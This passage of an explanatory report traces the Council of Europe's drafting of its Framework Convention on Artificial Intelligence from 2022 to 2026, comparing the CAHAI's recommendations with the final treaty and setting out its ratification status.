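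The committee asked Schneider to prepare a draft text well before the next plenary on 21-23 September, taking into account whatever the ministers decided in Turin. Delegations were to send written comments before then.

### The Turin session, 20 May 2022

The foreign ministers of the 46 remaining members met in Turin on 20 May, and the war dominated the session. The Council of Europe's *132nd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2022) lists the response to Russia's aggression directly after the adoption of the agenda. "Artificial intelligence and cybercrime" is one entry in a list of activities since the Hamburg session, next to the European Social Charter and the environment.

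On 24 May, Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, told the CAI's bureau that the ministers had welcomed the CAI's unanimous recommendation of a binding instrument for all sectors, according to the Council of Europe report of that meeting. The ministers had also told their Deputies to proceed quickly with the "appropriate instrument". Kleijssen added that the Committee of Ministers was still discussing the nature of this instrument.

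He did not explain what "nature" meant. The ministers had just welcomed a recommendation that the instrument be binding, so the open question was probably which kind of treaty to draft. The wording the Deputies chose in June supports this reading. Some governments may also have had doubts about having a treaty at all, since welcoming a recommendation is not quite the same as accepting it.

The target set in Hamburg was to start negotiations by the Turin session. The CAI had met by then, so the Ministers could call the target met, but delegations had no text to negotiate. The CAI's secretary, Kristian Bartholin, told the bureau that, as a consequence of Turin, the draft could go to delegations only by the end of June. Schneider, who was drafting it, could hardly finish without knowing what kind of instrument it would be.

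In the meantime, the bureau approved a roadmap for the six plenaries left for negotiations and an outline of the instrument, which would go to the Committee of Ministers for information. The secretariat was also preparing a version of the HUDERIA as an appendix to the instrument, a step that the CAHAI had treated as optional.

### The decision of 30 June 2022

The Deputies settled most of the question on 30 June 2022, in decision CM/Del/Dec(2022)1438/10.4. They instructed the CAI to proceed speedily with a "legally binding instrument of a transversal nature", as the European Commission quoted the decision seven weeks later. This was the first time the Ministers or their Deputies had told the committee to draft a treaty, 13 months after Hamburg and almost seven months after the CAHAI had recommended one.

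The table compares the decision with the terms of November 2021 and with the CAHAI's advice.

| Subject | Terms of reference, November 2021 | CAHAI paper, December 2021 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding instrument | The framework "can" include one | The framework "should" take this form | The CAI must draft one |
| Type of treaty | Not mentioned | No choice, but a preference for some direct rights | "convention" or "framework convention" |
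| Content | "including notably general common principles" | "general principles and specific legal norms" | "focused on general common principles" |
| Non-member states | Some may attend without a vote | Should find it easy to join | The instrument is "open to participation" by them |
| Other rules on AI | Consult international partners | Take account of existing and upcoming UN, EU and OECD rules | Take account of existing international frameworks and those "under development" |
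| Innovation | "conducive to innovation" | Freedom of research, regulatory sandboxes | "conducive to innovation" |

The Deputies followed the CAHAI's advice on three points. They ordered a binding treaty, opened it to non-member states, and told the CAI to respect rules that others were still writing. The last point mainly concerned the EU's AI Act, which was then before the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. The CAHAI was not the only influence on these decisions. The ministers had favoured a binding instrument since Hamburg, and the CAI had itself recommended the first two points in April.

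The Deputies departed most from the CAHAI's advice in their wording on the treaty's content. Under the November terms, the treaty would "notably" include general principles, which left room for much else. The CAHAI also wanted specific legal norms, including a right to human review and a procedure for banning systems with unacceptable risks. The Deputies now wanted a treaty "focused on" general principles. This did not forbid detailed rules, but any government that disliked them could cite the committee's own instructions against them.

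It also made a framework convention more likely, because a text of general principles fits poorly with the direct rights for individuals that the CAHAI had tended to favour. Yet the Deputies put both "convention" and "framework convention" in the decision, separated by a slash. They may have been unable to agree, or may have preferred to see a draft first. The CAI kept the ambiguity, and the decisions from its September plenary still had "framework" in brackets before "convention".

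The decision, as the Commission quoted it, also did not address national security or dual-use systems, which the CAHAI had left for further consideration. The Deputies took no position on bans, human review or independent supervision either. The CAI's deadline of 15 November 2023 still applied, so the negotiators had less than 17 months to settle these issues.

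## From the recommendations to the treaty text, 2022-2026

Schneider's zero draft, the first full treaty text, went to delegations in the summer of 2022, after the Deputies had ordered a binding instrument. According to the European Commission, the draft stayed close to the CAHAI's paper. It covered public and private providers and users of AI and excluded national defence. People affected by AI would have procedural rights regardless of a system's level of risk. Additional rules would apply to the public sector and to systems that posed "significant" or "unacceptable" risks, and an annex would later set out how to assess those risks. The negotiators later removed or loosened several of these features.

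### The EU's mandate and the closed drafting group

On 18 August 2022, the Commission asked the Council of the European Union for permission to negotiate on the EU's behalf. Its main reason was a "very significant overlap" between the zero draft and the AI Act, which was not yet law. Only the EU can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules, and the Commission argued that these include foreseeable rules not yet in force.

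The Commission also wanted a "disconnection clause", under which EU states that joined the treaty would apply EU law among themselves. France and Germany, for example, would follow the AI Act in their dealings with each other and the treaty in their dealings with Japan. Article 27 of the final treaty contains such a clause, on condition that applying EU law does not prejudice the treaty's object and purpose.

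The request delayed the negotiations. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) reports that the Commission unexpectedly told the CAI's September plenary that it needed more time. EU states could not negotiate individually until the mandate was settled, so the CAI postponed its next plenary from 23-25 November 2022 to 11-13 January 2023. Global Partners Digital objected that countries outside the EU, where the AI Act would apply only in part, would have to wait longer for binding rules.

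The postponement delayed the work by only seven weeks. A more lasting effect was probably that 27 of the 46 member states now negotiated largely through the Commission, which wanted a treaty fully consistent with EU law.

At the September plenary, the CAI also set up a drafting group made up only of potential parties to the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's list of decisions. This excluded the companies and civil society groups that attended as observers. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) on the January 2023 plenary, attributes the proposal to the United States, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. The ICC, itself an observer, disputed that the committee had ever formally approved it.

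In January, Slovenia and Austria were among the delegations that wanted to draw on the observers' expertise. The UK and the EU then asked the committee to uphold the decision, and the other delegations agreed. The Council of Europe recorded that the CAI considered the observers' concerns and did not revise its decision, but that it stressed the need for an "inclusive and transparent" process. Observers would receive each finished section before the next plenary, comment on it in writing and discuss it at the plenary.

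The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested on 17 January. Civil society groups also asked to at least watch the drafting sessions, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The closed group was defensible, because only the parties take on a treaty's obligations and governments find it easier to make concessions in private. But the secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to learn which government had asked for which change, so the reasons for some of the changes below can only be inferred.

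The negotiations overran the original deadline of November 2023. In the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), the Committee of Ministers extended the deadline to 30 April 2024 and specified the deliverable as a "Draft Framework Convention", which settled the type of treaty. In March 2024, the CAI held its last plenary before the treaty was adopted. The ministers adopted the text on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

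### What became of the CAHAI's recommendations

The table compares the Possible Elements paper with the treaty text that the Council of Europe (2024) published.

| Subject | CAHAI paper, 2021 | Framework Convention, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private actors | Same scope as public authorities | States must address the risks, but can choose measures other than the treaty's own rules (Art. 3) | Weakened |
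| National security | Left open | States need not apply the treaty (Art. 3) | Exempted, with no proposal to keep or drop |
| Defence | Excluded | Excluded (Art. 3) | Kept |
| Research | Covered, but free as a general rule | Exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Art. 3) | Weakened |
| Risk classes | Classes such as "low", "high" and "unacceptable" | Measures vary with severity and probability, but there are no classes (Arts. 1 and 16) | Dropped |
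| Bans and moratoria | Possible for unacceptable risks, on strict conditions | Each state assesses the need for them (Art. 16) | Weakened |
| Human review | Mandatory right in the public sector, with exceptions | General duties on oversight and safeguards (Arts. 8 and 15) | Dropped as a specific right |
| Remedies and notice | Rights to a remedy, to know that AI played a part and to know one is dealing with a machine | Qualified duties on states (Arts. 14 and 15) | Weakened |
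| Whistle-blowers | Protection recommended | No provision | Dropped |
| Civil liability | A common approach worth examining | General duty to ensure accountability (Art. 9) | Dropped |
| National supervision | Independent authorities "considered" | Independent oversight mandatory (Art. 26) | Kept and strengthened |
| Committee of the parties | Recommended | Conference of the Parties (Art. 23) | Kept |
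| Impact assessment | Part of the framework, with the HUDERIA as a non-binding model | Risk and impact management mandatory (Art. 16) | Duty kept, HUDERIA in a non-binding text |
| Accession by non-members | Should be easy | Negotiating states can sign, and others can join by invitation after entry into force (Arts. 30 and 31) | Kept |

The negotiators mostly kept the proposals on institutions and procedure. They were much less willing to give individuals specific rights or to place specific duties on companies.

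The paper's formal role was also modest. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) says that the Committee of Ministers had "taken note" of the paper before instructing the CAI. That favours the weaker of the two explanations for the Deputies' meeting of February 2022. However, the instruction the report quotes repeats wording that the Deputies had approved before the paper existed.

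### Private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state has to "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report says that such measures can be voluntary and that new legislation is not always necessary.

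The CAHAI wanted people to have a remedy against a bank that used AI to refuse them a loan. Under the treaty, whether they have one depends on which option their government chooses. A government that chooses the looser option might rely on a code of conduct for banks, although the code would still have to serve the treaty's purpose and could not reduce the state's existing human rights obligations.

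The Council of Europe defended the choice as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. The drafters also expected states that take the looser option to develop their approach over time. A treaty with one rule for all states would probably have attracted fewer non-European states.

The option nevertheless undercuts one of the CAHAI's main reasons for including those countries, which was to put companies working across borders under similar rules. By January 2024, Euractiv was reporting that the EU was preparing to oppose a private sector carve-out. In March, according to CAIDP, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, expressed concern about the draft's scope and clarity.

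The final wording is a compromise that neither exempts companies nor fully covers them. In the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the way the treaty covers public and private actors to the context in which states negotiated it.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists only three declarations on companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose the looser option of taking other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice.

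### National security, defence and research

States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The explanatory report lists the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's human rights covenants among the treaties that still apply.

On this view the exemption leaves no gap in the law, and governments avoid having to explain intelligence work to a new supervisory body. But the exemption also removes the AI treaty's main practical additions, such as documentation, risk management and independent oversight, where secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. Before a drafting session in September 2023, civil society groups warned that the exemption could help authoritarian governments, but the negotiators kept it.

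The groups got more of what they wanted on dual use. The drafters explained that the treaty still covers a system with a possible security use if its intended use is unrelated to national security. For example, it covers a model intended for sorting parcels even if an intelligence agency could also use it. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, unless national security interests are at stake.

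The drafters took the wording on defence from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute. They did not adopt Korff's narrower reading of that clause, though they noted that other international law still covers military AI.

The exemption for research is more limited and ends once a system becomes available for use. From then on, the system's design and development should in principle also comply with the treaty. Article 13 invites states to provide for regulatory sandboxes, as the CAHAI had proposed.

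### Human review, remedies and bans

The treaty almost always addresses states, which must "adopt or maintain" measures, and rarely gives a right directly to an individual. The explanatory report states that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations. They kept the principles at a "high level of generality" so that states could apply them in changing circumstances.

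The argument for general duties is that each state already has detailed human rights law, with its own courts and exceptions. The CAHAI had warned against duplicating that law. But general duties do little to fix the vagueness that its Feasibility Study had criticised.

The critics seem to have the better argument on human review. The CAHAI had unanimously adopted a right to human review, with an exception for "overriding grounds" broad enough to cover most situations governments might worry about. Article 15 does not mention human review, though a state can still provide it as one of the safeguards the article requires.

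In the invented welfare office from the discussion of the CAHAI's paper, a claimant whose payments stop should be able, under Article 14, to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. However, she gets the information only "where appropriate and applicable". The software must also have made or "substantially informed" the decision, whereas the CAHAI had written only "informed". If a caseworker signed the suspension, the office could argue that the fraud score played a minor part.

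The wording on notice is similarly soft. States must "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with an AI system, "as appropriate for the context". This allows for cases where notice would be pointless, but it also gives a reluctant government wide discretion over when to require notice.

Under Article 16, each state decides for itself whether a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If it decides that a use is incompatible, it must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another measure. The treaty does not mention social scoring or biometric surveillance, the two areas the CAHAI had drawn attention to. The European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the draft for lacking clear prohibitions.

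The CAHAI had not proposed any outright bans either, so the change is smaller than it looks. The negotiators also left out its strict conditions for imposing a ban. The treaty therefore leaves governments freer to impose bans than the CAHAI's paper would have, but puts little pressure on those that do not want them.

### Supervision and impact assessment

The negotiators went further than the CAHAI on national supervision. Article 26 requires every state to have at least one oversight mechanism that works independently and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs, whereas the CAHAI had only asked the negotiators to consider this. A state can give the task to an existing body, and what that body can enforce against companies will depend partly on how the state chose to cover them under the treaty.

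International supervision is weaker. Within two years of joining, each state must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot impose fines. Peer pressure may work on governments that care about their reputation, but its effect will be hard to judge before the first reports arrive.

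The impact assessment ended up with roughly the status the CAHAI had wanted. The zero draft would have put the method, known as the HUDERIA, in an annex, but in January 2023 the CAI decided to treat it as a separate, non-binding instrument. The ICC reported that companies feared a conflict with the AI Act and that several delegations were unsure who would carry out the assessments. Slovakia argued that making the tool compulsory for private companies could discourage them from using AI.

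States must still ensure that someone identifies and reduces risks throughout a system's life, keeps records and, where appropriate, tests the system before its first use. Each state can choose its own method, so this does not solve the problem of incomparable assessments that the CAHAI's policy group had identified.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Four more ratifications were needed, so the treaty could not enter into force before February 2027.

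The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states and five non-members: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Six of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

The EU signed the treaty on the first day. In 2025, the Commission moved towards ratification by proposing a decision to conclude the treaty, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at the foreign ministers' session in Chișinău.

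The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 states has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed and none has ratified.

The United States also signed on the first day but has not yet ratified, so the treaty would not bind it even if enough other states ratified to bring it into force. It had helped to shape the text and had reportedly proposed the closed drafting group.

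The slow pace also keeps new countries out, because states that did not take part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force. In November 2025, the CAI's secretariat told delegates that some of these states were interested, according to the Council of Europe's list of decisions.

Work on the HUDERIA could proceed without ratifications. The CAI discussed a first draft of the methodology in September 2024, and in June 2025 the Council of Europe held a three-day "HUDERIA Academy" to help people apply it. Ukraine tried it out with startups. At its last plenary, on 3-5 November 2025, the CAI adopted further resources for the first stage, Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), as a non-binding tool. The secretariat proposed a feasibility study on putting the wider HUDERIA Model into practice, so the CAHAI's problem of making the assessment workable was still unsolved.

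The CAI's mandate ended on 31 December 2025. Its successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET). At the November plenary, the CAI had asked its secretariat and bureau to prepare its ongoing work for the new committee, subject to the Committee of Ministers' decision to create it.
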